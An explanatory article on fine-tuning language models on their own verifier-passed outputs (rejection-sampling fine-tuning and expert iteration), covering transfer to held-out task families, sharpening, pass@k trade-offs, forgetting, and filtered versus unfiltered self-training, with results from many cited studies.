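# Fine-Tuning a Language Model on Its Own Successful Outputs: Does It Help on New Kinds of Task?

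## What does it mean to train a model on its own successes and test it on new kinds of task?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer trains the model further on example outputs, adjusting its weights to make those outputs more probable. The examples traditionally came from people, but they can also come from the model itself when a program can check the answers, as when a test suite checks a bug fix. The model attempts each task several times, a program identifies the attempts that worked, and the developer fine-tunes the model on those. Models trained this way usually improve on the kind of task they practised. It is less clear whether they also improve on kinds of task absent from the training. This matters because developers can build checkable practice tasks for only a few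 of the jobs the model will later do.

### One round of the loop

Training a model on its own successes is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or RFT. For example, one task might be to fix a Python library whose weekday function gives wrong results in leap years. The task consists of a snapshot of the code, a short description of the symptom and a test suite. The model works through a harness, the software that gives it tools, limits and a message format. In this case it can run shell commands, search and edit files, and submit a patch. The model makes ten attempts, which differ because sampling is random. Several change the wrong function, one never submits anything, and three make the tests pass. The test suite is the verifier, a program that determines whether an output is correct. The success filter is the rule that keeps only outputs the verifier passed. Each attempt that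 is kept is added to the training set as a trajectory, the full record of actions, tool outputs and final answer. The developer does the same for thousands of tasks, fine-tunes the model on the pooled trajectories, and compares it with the base (the model before this fine-tuning) on tasks outside the training set.

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a round with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters. They selected 7,249 tasks from public Python repositories, let the model attempt each one ten times and kept the 6,548 trajectories whose patches passed the tests, about 9% of all attempts. One pass of SFT on these raised the model's success on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, from 11.4% to 20.5%. Some of that gain probably came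 from better formatting and instruction-following, since the base model failed mainly because it followed instructions poorly and wrote badly formatted commands, and the training signal excluded every turn that had triggered a formatting error. Golubev and colleagues later raised the success rate to 39.0% with reinforcement learning, which also uses failed attempts, so RFT accounts for only the first nine points of the improvement.

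These percentages are pass@1, the probability that a single sample is correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. For a task that the model solves with probability p on each independent try, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. The base model's pass@10 was 31.0%, compared with the roughly 70% it would have been if the model's successes had been spread evenly across the benchmark, with p = 0.114 on every task. The successes were concentrated in a minority of tasks, and filtering ten attempts at any of the other tasks for success would have left nothing to train on.

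Expert iteration repeats RFT on the model's own outputs in rounds, with each new round sampling from the model trained in the previous one. Developers either fine-tune the base model afresh each round, which *AdaSTaR* (2025) calls resetting, or continue training the previous round's model, which it calls accumulating. Some developers update all the weights, while others leave the original model fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added weights, commonly using a method called LoRA.

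### The model's own outputs and a teacher's

The term RFT covers training on another model's samples as well as on the model's own. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) defines it with a teacher as the sampler, and in its experiments two models are trained on a third model's correct solutions to mathematics problems. Work on software agents often uses a teacher too. For *SWE-smith* (2025), a strong model generated the trajectories and a student model trained only on those that resolved their task. *Marathoner* (2026) ran Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, on 53,000 tasks in each of three harnesses, kept the 40,820 trajectories that passed every unit test, and fine-tuned another model on them. All three are examples of teacher distillation, which is fine-tuning on the outputs of a different, usually stronger, model.

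The source of the outputs can greatly affect the result. In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) compared fine-tuning a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters on its own outputs and on those of Codex, a much stronger model. Before fine-tuning, GPT-Neo solved 7.5% of a set of test puzzles within 100 tries. After fine-tuning on a million puzzles and solutions of its own, all verified by a Python interpreter, it solved 20.6%. After fine-tuning on a million verified puzzles from Codex, it solved 38.2%.

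This distinction matters for transfer because a teacher's trajectories can contain methods that the student would almost never have produced. A distilled student that does well on a new kind of task may therefore be drawing on the teacher's knowledge. When a model trains on its own successes, it learns only from outputs it could already produce, so any improvement has to come from making existing behaviour more reliable or extending it to new situations.

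### Four distances

A task family is a group of tasks that share a generator, a template, a code file, a repository or a kind of problem. A family is held out if none of its tasks were used in training. Transfer is a change in success on held-out families caused by training on other families. A gain is stronger evidence of transfer when the test tasks differ more from the training tasks.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) describes a program that seeds faults in a working repository. It alters the code until a test that used to pass fails, then checks that undoing the change repairs it. The program gives the model the damaged code and a description of the symptom, but not the failing tests. Suppose, for example, that all the training tasks are faults of this sort in one file, `parser.py`, of a small library.

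| Distance from training | Test task in the example | What could produce a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | A fault the model has already practised on | Recall of the patch |
| New task, trained family | Another fault in `parser.py` | Familiarity with that file |
| Held-out family | A fault in another file of the library or, farther off, in another repository | Better fault-finding, or better use of the harness |
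| Different domain | A defect in microcontroller firmware, checked in an emulator | Skill that does not depend on the language, tools or type of program |

Shuffling all the tasks and setting some aside as a test set reaches only the second row. Suppose there are fifty files with ten faults each, and a random fifth of the 500 tasks is reserved for testing. The training set will contain no other fault from a reserved fault's file only if the other nine were all reserved too, and the chance of that is below one in a million. Practically every test task therefore comes from a file the model has trained on. A model that has only learned what each file is supposed to do will score well, so a high score doesn't show that the model has become better at repairing code.

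To test the third distance, the developer has to reserve whole families before the model attempts any tasks. Schröder treats each file as a family in a set of small purpose-built repositories. In one experiment, the exam consisted of reserved files from six repositories and every file from two others that were not used in training, so it covered both new files in familiar repositories and new repositories. The same model also practised on firmware faults, so its firmware exam tested held-out families within a practised domain. Firmware would count as a different domain only for a model that had trained on no firmware faults.

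In *Openhagen Worlds*, Lorup (2026) draws the boundary differently. He defines a family as a generator of puzzles or simulated experiments together with its verifier, and keeps some families out of all training while leaving named relatives of theirs in it. Any such boundary can leave the source of a gain ambiguous, because tasks in different families may still share a harness, and a model that has learned only to format its commands correctly will improve on all the tasks that share it. Schröder planned to measure how much of a gain came from learning the tool protocol alone by training a second adapter on a different repository as a control.

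### From expert iteration to ReST-EM

Expert iteration began with the board game Hex. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) paired a slow expert, a tree search that simulated thousands of continuations before each move, with a fast apprentice, a neural network trained to predict the expert's choices. The network then guided the next search, and the improved search supplied the next training set. At one stage of the work, search guided by the network won 97% of its games against unguided search. Language-model versions keep this cycle but mostly replace the search with sampling from the model and checking the answers. Sampling yields only what the model already produces occasionally, whereas a tree search can find strong moves far from those the network would have proposed.

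Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran into this limit in *STaR*. They prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to write out its reasoning before each answer, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, retrained the original model on it and repeated. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, reached 68.8%, against 36.6% with prompting alone. But the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because failures add nothing to the training set. Their remedy, called rationalization, was to show the model the correct answer, let it write reasoning that led there, and delete the hint before training. This raised accuracy to 72.5%. Bad reasoning can still pass the filter, since a guess on a five-way question is right a fifth of the time. The main results are for new questions from the datasets the model practised on. The closest test to a new kind of task was addition,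 where the model solved many sums of nine and ten digits after practising only on shorter ones, though longer sums are a harder version of the same task.

Haluptzok and colleagues applied the loop to programming and had the model write the problems too. Each problem was a short Python function that returns True when given a correct solution, so the interpreter could check any answer by running it. The model made 128 attempts at each puzzle it had written, and the filter kept the shortest correct solutions, up to eight per puzzle. Most of the benefit came in the first round, from only 25,000 examples; the second round used a million and added little. The test puzzles came from the same distribution as the human-written puzzles in the prompts, which is again the second distance. The researchers called transfer between domains "a difficult challenge" and warned that training on millions of puzzles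 might make a model forget other things, such as English.

The name rejection-sampling fine-tuning comes from *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). They first fine-tuned LLaMA models on human solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. They then sampled 100 solutions per problem from each model, removed incorrect solutions and those that repeated the same equations, and added the rest to the human data. Training on the combined data raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new problems from the same dataset from 35.9% to 41.7%, but did not improve the 33-billion-parameter model. The larger model produced more correct solutions per problem than the smaller one (88.7 against 53.3) but fewer distinct ones (2.8 against 5.3), and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the number of distinct solutions matters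 more than the number of correct samples. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on its own solutions pooled with those of other models raised its accuracy to 49.3%.

In the same year, Gulcehre and colleagues introduced Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for machine translation, where quality is a graded score rather than pass or fail. One Grow step samples a dataset, and several Improve steps then train on the samples that score above a threshold, which rises with each step. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) simplified the method into ReST-EM, named after expectation-maximization, the statistical procedure it follows. They used a pass-or-fail reward, added no human solutions, and restarted each round from the base model, whereas ReST continued from the previous model. According to their comparison, the earlier papers on STaR, RFT and ReST did not evaluate held-out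 tasks.

Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models to write code using the 2,342 introductory training problems of APPS, a collection of programming exercises with test cases. They sampled 64 solutions per problem and kept at most ten correct ones, so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. Success on new APPS problems rose by 5.6 percentage points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger. It also rose on HumanEval, a separate benchmark of short Python functions not used in training. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first round. Further rounds lowered the scores on both benchmarks, while success on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting to a small set of problems. Their mathematics experiment supports this explanation, since it had about three times as many training problems and additional rounds kept helping,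 both on the dataset used for training and on a second one.

They also compared restarting from the base model each round with continuing from the previous round's model. The two procedures did about equally well on new APPS problems, but restarting transferred substantially better to HumanEval. A developer who tested only on APPS would have seen no reason to prefer either, so a score on new tasks from a family used in training cannot replace a score on a held-out family.

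Improvement on HumanEval after training on APPS is limited evidence of transfer, though, because both benchmarks ask for a small Python program that meets a written description and check it with unit tests. The comparison between restarting and continuing used a single model. In another experiment, accuracy fell slightly when Singh and colleagues doubled the number of training questions from 2,000 to 4,000, which they attributed to run-to-run variation that they lacked the resources to measure. Newer experiments choose the excluded task families in advance and make them less similar to the training tasks. Lorup used expert iteration, with a capped share of teacher episodes added, to train a 9-billion-parameter model on *Openhagen Worlds* families, and found modest gains on the trained families that only partly carried over to the held-out ones.

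## What does training on filtered successes change in the model?

RFT raises the probability of outputs that passed the verifier, on the tasks where they passed. Success on other tasks changes only as a side effect, because the model uses the same weights for every task. This side effect can improve or reduce success on those other tasks.

### The training objective

Write x for a task, y for an output and π(y | x) for the probability that the model produces y when given x. The base is π₀. The reward r(x, y) is 1 if the output passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. RFT on a model's own outputs maximises

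J(π) = E[ r(x, y) log π(y | x) ], with y sampled from π₀,

where E is the average over the training tasks and the sampled outputs. The zero reward removes every failure, and what remains is ordinary SFT on the successes.

Reinforcement learning aims directly at the success rate, E[ r(x, y) ] with y sampled from the current model π. Its gradient is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the success rate fastest. Since the derivative of π equals π times the derivative of log π, that gradient is

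∇E[ r(x, y) ] = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ], with y sampled from π.

The gradient of J is the same expression with y sampled from π₀. At the start of training, π and π₀ are the same model, so the first step of RFT is a step of reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward. The two methods differ from the second step on, because reinforcement learning samples new outputs from the updated model while RFT keeps training on the outputs sampled from π₀.

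Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, showed that RFT raises a lower bound on the success rate. They wrote the success rate as an average over the base's outputs, weighting each by the ratio z = π/π₀, and then replaced z with 1 + log z, which is never larger. The result is J plus a constant, so increasing J raises the bound. The bound equals the success rate when the model is identical to the base, and loosens as the model moves away from it. Long training on one batch of outputs can therefore keep increasing J with little further gain in the success rate.

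A model with unlimited capacity and data would end at

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) r(x, y) / p(x),

where p(x) is the base's success rate on task x. This is the base's own distribution conditioned on success. Suppose that on the leap-year task the base produces one correct patch in 20% of attempts, a second in 8% and a third in 2%, and fails in the other 70%. After training, the three patches would appear in about 67%, 27% and 7% of attempts. Their proportions stay the same and no fourth patch appears. If the third patch passes only because the test suite is weak, it becomes more common along with the sound ones.

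Many other distributions would also pass every time, but *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that the conditioned one is the closest to the base in KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. Harder tasks require a larger change in the model's behaviour, because the distance is −log p(x), which is 0.2 for a task that the base solves 80% of the time and 4.6 for one that it solves 1% of the time.

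Real training falls short of this ideal, partly because models learn general habits as well as particular outputs. Qin and Springenberg illustrate the problem with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right lever always does. An agent that pulls each equally often collects twice as many successes from the right lever, so after SFT on those successes it pulls the right lever two-thirds of the time. Its average reward rises from 3/4 to 5/6, although always pulling right would give 1. Each further round of expert iteration doubles the odds of pulling right, which raises the probability to 4/5 and then 8/9. The agent keeps pulling the left lever because the filter removes the failures that would show it is worse. A coding agent's habit of submitting a patch without first running the tests could survive in the same way, since it sometimes works.

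Qin and Springenberg proposed weighting each kept output by how much more probable it has become during training, which in the lever example leads to the best policy. They also trained a language model this way on 1,000 reasoning traces from another model, so their language-model evidence is about distillation from a teacher. The model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a thirty-question mathematics contest, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same traces, a difference of three questions. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes a related argument that, without negative examples, the objective keeps the model near whatever produced the data, which limits progress until the developer draws new samples.

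### How practice on one task reaches another

J contains no term for any task outside the training set, so any transfer to other tasks depends on the neural network using the same weights for different tasks. If the model were instead a lookup table with a separate entry for each task, RFT would change only the entries for the practised tasks.

Let p(a) be the success rate on a practised task a, and p(b) the rate on a held-out task b. One training step of size η on task a changes the weights by η∇p(a). For a small step, the effect on b is approximately

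change in p(b) ≈ η ∇p(b) · ∇p(a).

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the changes that help a also help b, the sum is positive and training transfers to b. If the gradients involve unrelated weights or the products cancel out, b stays the same, and if the gradients conflict, b gets worse. With many practised tasks, the change on b is the sum of the helpful and harmful effects.

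Suppose a model is trained on its successful fixes to a fault in `parser.py`, then tested on a fault in another repository. Both tasks require well-formed commands and an edit in the right place, so weight changes that make these more likely can help on both. Training can also teach the model what the parser should return, but that knowledge hardly helps with the fault in the other repository.

The gradient ∇p(b) equals p(b) multiplied by the average gradient of log π over successful outputs on b, so, other things being equal, the gain on b is proportional to its current success rate. A step that lifts one held-out family from 20% to 22% would lift another from 1% to only 1.1%. A test of a few hundred attempts could not detect that smaller gain, so a flat score on a very hard family is weak evidence that nothing transferred.

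All this holds for one small step. A real run takes many steps, the gradients change along the way, and common optimisers rescale the update for each weight. Shenfeld and colleagues measured interference between tasks directly, much as the formula describes it, in a three-layer network far simpler than a language model. They first trained the network on images of digits and of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. At each step they compared the weight update with the gradient of the error on clothing. The steps that most changed the network's answers on digits tended to point more in the direction that increased the clothing error.

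### Which tasks supply the examples

Because only successes enter J, each task's weight in the training set depends on how often the base model already solves it. For example, a developer might make four attempts at every task in three families of 100 tasks each, which the base model solves with probability 0.8, 0.2 and 0.01 per attempt, respectively. The developer can keep every success or at most one per task.

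| Base success per attempt | Expected successes | Share if all are kept | Chance that a task yields any | Share if one per task is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 320 | 79% | 99.8% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 80 | 20% | 59% | 36% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 1% | 3.9% | 2% |

Keeping every success means that four-fifths of the data comes from the easiest family. Keeping one success per task raises the middle family's share, but the hardest family still supplies only about four examples, because about 96 of its tasks produce no successes. Luck determines which tasks supply those examples. Giving each of the hardest tasks the middle family's 59% chance of at least one success would take 89 attempts per task instead of four.

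These counts exaggerate how much the easy family changes the model early in training. If every attempt passed, the filter would remove nothing, and the average gradient would be zero, because a fair sample of a model's own outputs already matches its probabilities. Reinforcement learning commonly subtracts the pass rate from the reward, as in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), which reduces noise and leaves the average gradient unchanged. Each success then has a weight of 0.2 in the easy family, 0.8 in the middle one and 0.99 in the hardest. The successes have total weights of 64, 64 and 4, and the failures in each family have an equal negative weight. If successes and failures differ about as much in each family, the easy and middle families affect the model equally at first.

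This cancellation holds only for the average over many samples, and only at the first step. RFT usually makes several passes over a fixed set, so the 320 easy outputs become more probable just because they are in the set. Keeping one output per task also weights each task by its pass@4, so the first step no longer follows the gradient of the average success rate and gives harder tasks relatively more influence.

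Real task sets can be just as uneven. When Deng and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on a large mathematics dataset, the model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost always failed about 18%. When they built training sets from the model's solutions, they dropped any problem it failed in all 16 samples. With a success filter, the model can improve on such problems only through training on other tasks.

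### Sharpening, and success over several attempts

Training can help even if it adds no outputs that the base model could not produce. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe the gain as sharpening, a shift of probability toward responses that already score highest by some measure taken from the model itself. Their theory uses the simplest such measure, the probability that the base model gives to the whole response. A model that writes one token at a time often misses its own most probable response, and finding that response can require a very large search. Training on the best of many samples adds no new information, but it makes the model more likely to produce such responses without the search, so a good answer that used to take fifty samples may now take one.

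In experiments with seven models on six tasks, Huang and colleagues found that choosing the most probable of 50 responses often beat the usual method of picking the most likely token at each step. They also proved that the number of samples required for sharpening grows with the average of 1/π₀, where π₀ is the probability of the best response. They call this average coverage. If the best response has a probability of 1%, its value in the average is 100.

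RFT also sharpens the model, but it uses an outside verifier to identify correct responses. It can therefore promote a correct answer that the base model gives only a tenth of the time, where sharpening by probability alone would favour a more common mistake. Shafayat and colleagues tested reinforcement learning without this information by rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B when an answer agreed with the majority of the model's own 32 attempts. At first, accuracy on separate contest problems rose about as fast as it did in training with the true answers. On the hardest of three training sets, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, and the model ended up giving nearly the same final answer to every question. Accuracy continued to improve when the model was trained with the true answers.

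Even with a perfect verifier, sharpening can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. Once nearly all the probability is on one response, extra attempts mostly repeat it. Suppose a symptom has two possible causes, A in 70% of tasks and B in 30%, each needing a different fix, and the model can't tell from the description which cause is present. The base model tries the fix for A in 60% of attempts and the fix for B in 40%, which gives a pass@1 of 54% and a pass@4 of 94%. The A fix succeeds more often, so it supplies 78% of the successes. If RFT teaches the model to try the A fix 78% of the time and the B fix 22%, pass@1 rises to 61% and pass@4 falls to 89%. A second round raises pass@1 to 66% and lowers pass@4 to 81%.

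The loss occurs because the model can't tell the two causes apart. A model that learned to inspect the code and identify the cause could improve on both measures. Comparing pass@1 and pass@k on held-out families therefore helps show what kind of gain has occurred. If pass@1 rises and pass@k at a large k stays flat, the model is probably more reliable at finding solutions the base model could already find in several tries. If pass@k rises as well, the model can now solve some tasks that were almost out of reach.

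A falling pass@k also means that fewer tasks contribute to the next round of expert iteration, because with k attempts per task, pass@k is the share of tasks that yield at least one training example. In the example above, this share drops from 94% to 89% and then to 81%, and the tasks that disappear are those that needed the less common fix.

### Own outputs, a teacher's outputs and forgetting

Fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs tends to change a model more than fine-tuning on its own. When SFT raises the probability of a token that currently has probability q, it pushes up the token's internal score in proportion to 1 − q. A token with 95% probability gets a push of 0.05, and one with 1% probability gets 0.99. A model's own outputs consist mostly of tokens to which it already gives high probability. A teacher's outputs contain more unlikely tokens, many of which may reflect the teacher's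 phrasing or order of work and have no bearing on whether the answer is right. The pushes from a model's own unfiltered outputs also cancel on average, whereas even unfiltered teacher outputs move the model toward the teacher.

One remedy, proposed in *On the Generalization of SFT*, is to multiply each token's loss by the token's current probability, so that unlikely tokens affect training less. A follow-up, *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, proves that this weighting gives a tighter bound on the reinforcement-learning objective than standard SFT, but also gives evidence that training becomes unstable on some tasks.

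A large change to the model can damage abilities unrelated to the practised task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks, including HumanEval. Reinforcement learning left scores on those benchmarks nearly unchanged, whereas SFT reached similar results on the new task only with substantial drops in those scores. For mathematics and science, the SFT examples came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, so this comparison changes both the training method and the source of the outputs.

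Another experiment on the science questions separated the effect of training on the model's own outputs from the effect of learning from failures. The model sampled its own answers at every step and trained only on the correct ones, with no penalty for failures. It behaved much like a model trained with full reinforcement learning, while an offline method that added negative examples from another model behaved like SFT on a teacher's outputs. The protection therefore came from training on the model's own outputs and did not require learning from failures.

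Across these runs, the KL divergence between the base and trained models on the new task predicted forgetting well. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language-model experiments and 96% in the small image network, where measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. This suggests that forgetting depends more on how much the model's outputs change than on how far its weights move. The source of the training examples also matters less than how close they are to the base model's own outputs. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train the image network on the correct labels nearest to its existing answers, it forgot even less than under reinforcement learning.

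Unlike that version, RFT as developers usually run it samples once and then takes many steps. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested this form by drawing five responses per prompt from the initial model, keeping the correct ones and training on them for two passes. The table gives the average number of percentage points that two small models lost on tasks they had not been trained on.

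| Model and practised task | Own outputs, sampled once | Outputs of a 70B teacher | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruction following | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instruction following | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic puzzles | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

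Training on their own outputs changed the models less, as measured by KL divergence, than training on the teacher's outputs in five of the six cases, but it caused less forgetting in only three. Across all runs, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so the rule Shenfeld and colleagues proposed holds only loosely here. The learning rate explains part of the forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that a rate ten times smaller reduced forgetting, but the models then scored lower on the practised task, even after more passes. Another likely cause is the small number of examples per prompt. The closeness result applies to the base model's full distribution of successes, whereas training repeatedly on at most five responses per prompt pushes the model toward those exact responses.

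Sampling new outputs during training helped a great deal. When Chen and colleagues did this from the current model at the start of each pass, two Qwen models matched or exceeded the scores of SFT on the teacher's outputs, with little or no forgetting. This favours expert iteration over a single long round, at least when each round continues from the previous model. Singh and colleagues instead restarted from the base model each round, which meant training it on outputs from a model that had already moved away from it. They still found better transfer to HumanEval with restarts. No experiment here compares the two procedures on both transfer and forgetting.

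Forgetting also makes held-out results harder to interpret, because a negative inner product lowers the score on a held-out family, while a positive one raises it. A family's score may stay the same because gains from better use of the harness were offset by equal losses elsewhere. In that case, a task-by-task comparison can show that the trained model solves some tasks the base model failed and fails others the base model solved.

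## Which outputs should be kept, and how much do they help on the practised tasks?

It is not settled how much of the improvement on practised kinds of task depends on keeping only the successful outputs. After training on their own unchecked outputs, some models got worse, but one improved by almost 13 points.

### Gains on new tasks of the practised kind

Golubev and colleagues' RFT model, which gained nine points on SWE-bench Verified, also improved on two monthly batches of tasks from SWE-rebench, the collection that supplied the practice tasks. Training excluded both months. Success rose from 14.5% to 22.5% on the May batch and from 14.6% to 21.0% on the June batch. The standard errors were between 1 and 1.5 points, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gains.

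Pass@10 on SWE-bench Verified also rose, from 31.0% to 43.0%. The model may have learned to solve tasks it could almost never solve before. Better formatting could also explain the rise, because a model that keeps writing malformed commands can fail all ten attempts at a bug it is able to fix. On the monthly batches, pass@10 rose by 5.0 and 7.3 points. Judging by the percentages, each batch had about 40 tasks, so each gain amounts to two or three tasks.

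Formatting should matter less in *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), because Zhou, Jiang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 300 human solutions to introductory APPS problems. The resulting model attempted each of 1,500 other training problems eight times and produced at least one fully correct program for 527 of them. Training on 1,300 of its correct programs, together with the human solutions, raised success on 470 new APPS problems from 20.4% to 25.5%, averaged over eight training runs. Pass@8 rose from 41.5% to 44.8%.

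### What a correctness check adds

Zhou and colleagues also trained the model on two other sets of 1,300 of its own programs. Training on programs that passed at least half of the tests, but not all, raised success by 2.1 points, compared with 5.2 points for fully correct programs. Training on valid Python programs that failed at least one test left success almost unchanged (−0.1 points) and lowered pass@8 by 3.2 points. The three sets covered different problems, which might have explained the result. But when the comparison used only the 173 training problems common to all three sets, correct programs still raised success by 3.3 points more than partly correct ones.

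A further experiment varied the share of correct programs while keeping the problems and the total number of programs fixed.

| Share of training programs that were correct | Gain on new problems, in points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 |
| 75% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 1.9 |

The gain is almost proportional to the share of correct programs. In this setting, wrong programs did little harm themselves and mostly took up places that correct ones could have filled. Rejecting correct programs affected the gain much less than accepting wrong ones did. When Zhou and colleagues hid three-quarters of each problem's correct programs and filled the training set from the rest, the gain changed by only 0.03 points. Letting in a quarter of false positives reduced it by 1.6 points. A developer with plenty of attempts to choose from can therefore use a strict filter with little effect on the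 gain.

Unchecked outputs did far more damage in an experiment with long agent trajectories. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) describes fine-tuning GLM-4.6, a large open-weight model, on its own attempts to reproduce changes from nine software repositories. In the filtered version, another copy of GLM-4.6 compared each patch with the human developers' patch and scored it from 0 to 1. Only trajectories scoring at least 0.8 entered the training set. The filtered and unfiltered versions both used 1,181 tasks.

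| Benchmark | Base | Trained without the filter | Trained with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.8% | 9.0% | 61.8% |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 15.7% | 0.0% | 14.4% |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 52.2% | 32.2% | 54.4% |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 67.5% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 6.2% | 4.6% | 16.9% |
| Average | 40.5% | 20.5% | 42.1% |

The filter mainly prevented training from damaging the model. The filtered model's average score was more than double that of the model trained on unfiltered outputs, but only 1.6 points above the base model's. All of that 1.6-point gain came from SciCode, as the average over the other four benchmarks fell slightly, from 49.1% to 48.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to the practised tasks, the gain was one point.

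Incorrect patches may not be the only cause of the collapse. Training on 2,786 trajectories that the same pipeline produced from single pull requests (proposed code changes) cut the SWE-bench Verified score to 16.6%, while training on 239 trajectories that each covered a chain of related pull requests raised it to 63.2%. The loss was also averaged over tokens, which gives longer trajectories more influence. If failed attempts tended to run longer, they would have had a disproportionate influence on the unfiltered training.

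The judge in this filter also had access to the human patch, which the model did not, and could send the model comments for up to three revisions. The accepted trajectories may therefore contain hints about the correct answer, even though the model wrote every action itself.

### Can the model check its own work?

A program or a reference solution isn't always available. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, had Qwen3 models judge their own solutions to mathematics, science and programming questions without running any code or seeing any answers. The check has three stages:

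1. The model reads only the solution, infers what question it answers, and judges whether that matches the original question.
2. It checks the facts and logic.
3. It judges whether the solution is correct.

In the main experiments, the model sampled eight solutions per question and repeated each checking stage five times. A solution entered the training set only if every judgement was favourable. Since the first stage takes two calls to the model, checking all eight solutions can take 160 calls.

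For programming, Lee and Liang tested the models on two sets of recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest questions. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 45.1% to 49.0% on one set and from 37.5% to 41.9% on the other. Its average gain was 4.2 points, compared with 2.1 for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 5.0 for an 8-billion-parameter model. The 8.3 points in the paper's abstract are the sum of the 4-billion-parameter model's two gains. When trained on its unfiltered solutions, that model scored lower on both sets than it had before training.

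The extra stages appear to have helped. In mathematics, asking the model only whether a solution was correct gave an average gain of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the full procedure with the same number of samples and repeated votes. Strict voting worked poorly when the model had sampled few solutions, because too few survived. If the model consistently misses an error at every stage, more votes will not remove it.

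### Improvement without any check

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, fine-tuned models on their own solutions without filtering for correctness. They sampled one solution from a model for each of about 10,000 competitive-programming problems and removed only empty answers and single-line stubs. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on a recent set of LiveCodeBench problems, and its pass@5 rose even more, from 53.5% to 71.6%. All six models they tested improved, by 2.1 to 12.9 points.

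Training on a fair sample of a model's own outputs should change nothing on average. Zhang and colleagues skewed the sample in two ways. They changed the temperature, which controls randomness. At temperature T, a token with probability p is drawn with probability proportional to p^(1/T), so a temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more common. They also truncated the choice at each step, keeping only the highest-ranked tokens.

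They propose that these settings help because code contains two kinds of position. At a "lock", the syntax and earlier code leave essentially one right token, and any other breaks the program. At a "fork", several tokens are reasonable and lead to different solutions, such as a loop or a recursive function. Raising the temperature makes the model vary its approach at the forks instead of repeating the same one, but it also causes more mistakes at the locks.

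A simplified example shows how altered sampling can ease this conflict. Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 99%, and 10,000 wrong tokens share the other 1% equally. At a fork, three good options have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 9%, with the same 1% tail. Sampling at temperature 2 from only the ten most likely tokens keeps the right token at the lock at about 99% but makes the options at the fork more even, at 48%, 34% and 18%. A model trained on such samples would explore more at forks without making more mistakes at locks.

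If training only copied these settings into the weights, the base model should do equally well when decoded with suitable settings. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of temperatures on the base model, but it never scored above 43.5%, 11.8 points below the trained model. They argue that training changes different positions in different ways, which no single decoding setting can do. Their search mainly varied temperature, so another combination of settings might have come closer.

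Training on deliberately bad data gave the most striking evidence that correctness was not essential. Zhang and colleagues sampled at temperature 2 without truncation, which in the example above would cut the right token's share at the lock from 99% to 9%. About 62% of the resulting outputs contained no usable code, and many others turned into gibberish partway through. Training on them still raised success to 48.1%, provided that truncation removed unlikely tokens at test time. That score is the best among several checkpoints and temperatures, but neighbouring combinations came within a point or two.

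The size of the improvement depends heavily on the settings. In a separate search over sampling settings with the same 30-billion-parameter model, the best result was 49.7%, well below the main result of 55.3%. Sampling may also help explain why unfiltered training hurt the model in Lee and Liang's experiment, which used a temperature of 0.8. A temperature below 1 makes the choices at forks less even, while Zhang and colleagues recommend making them more even.

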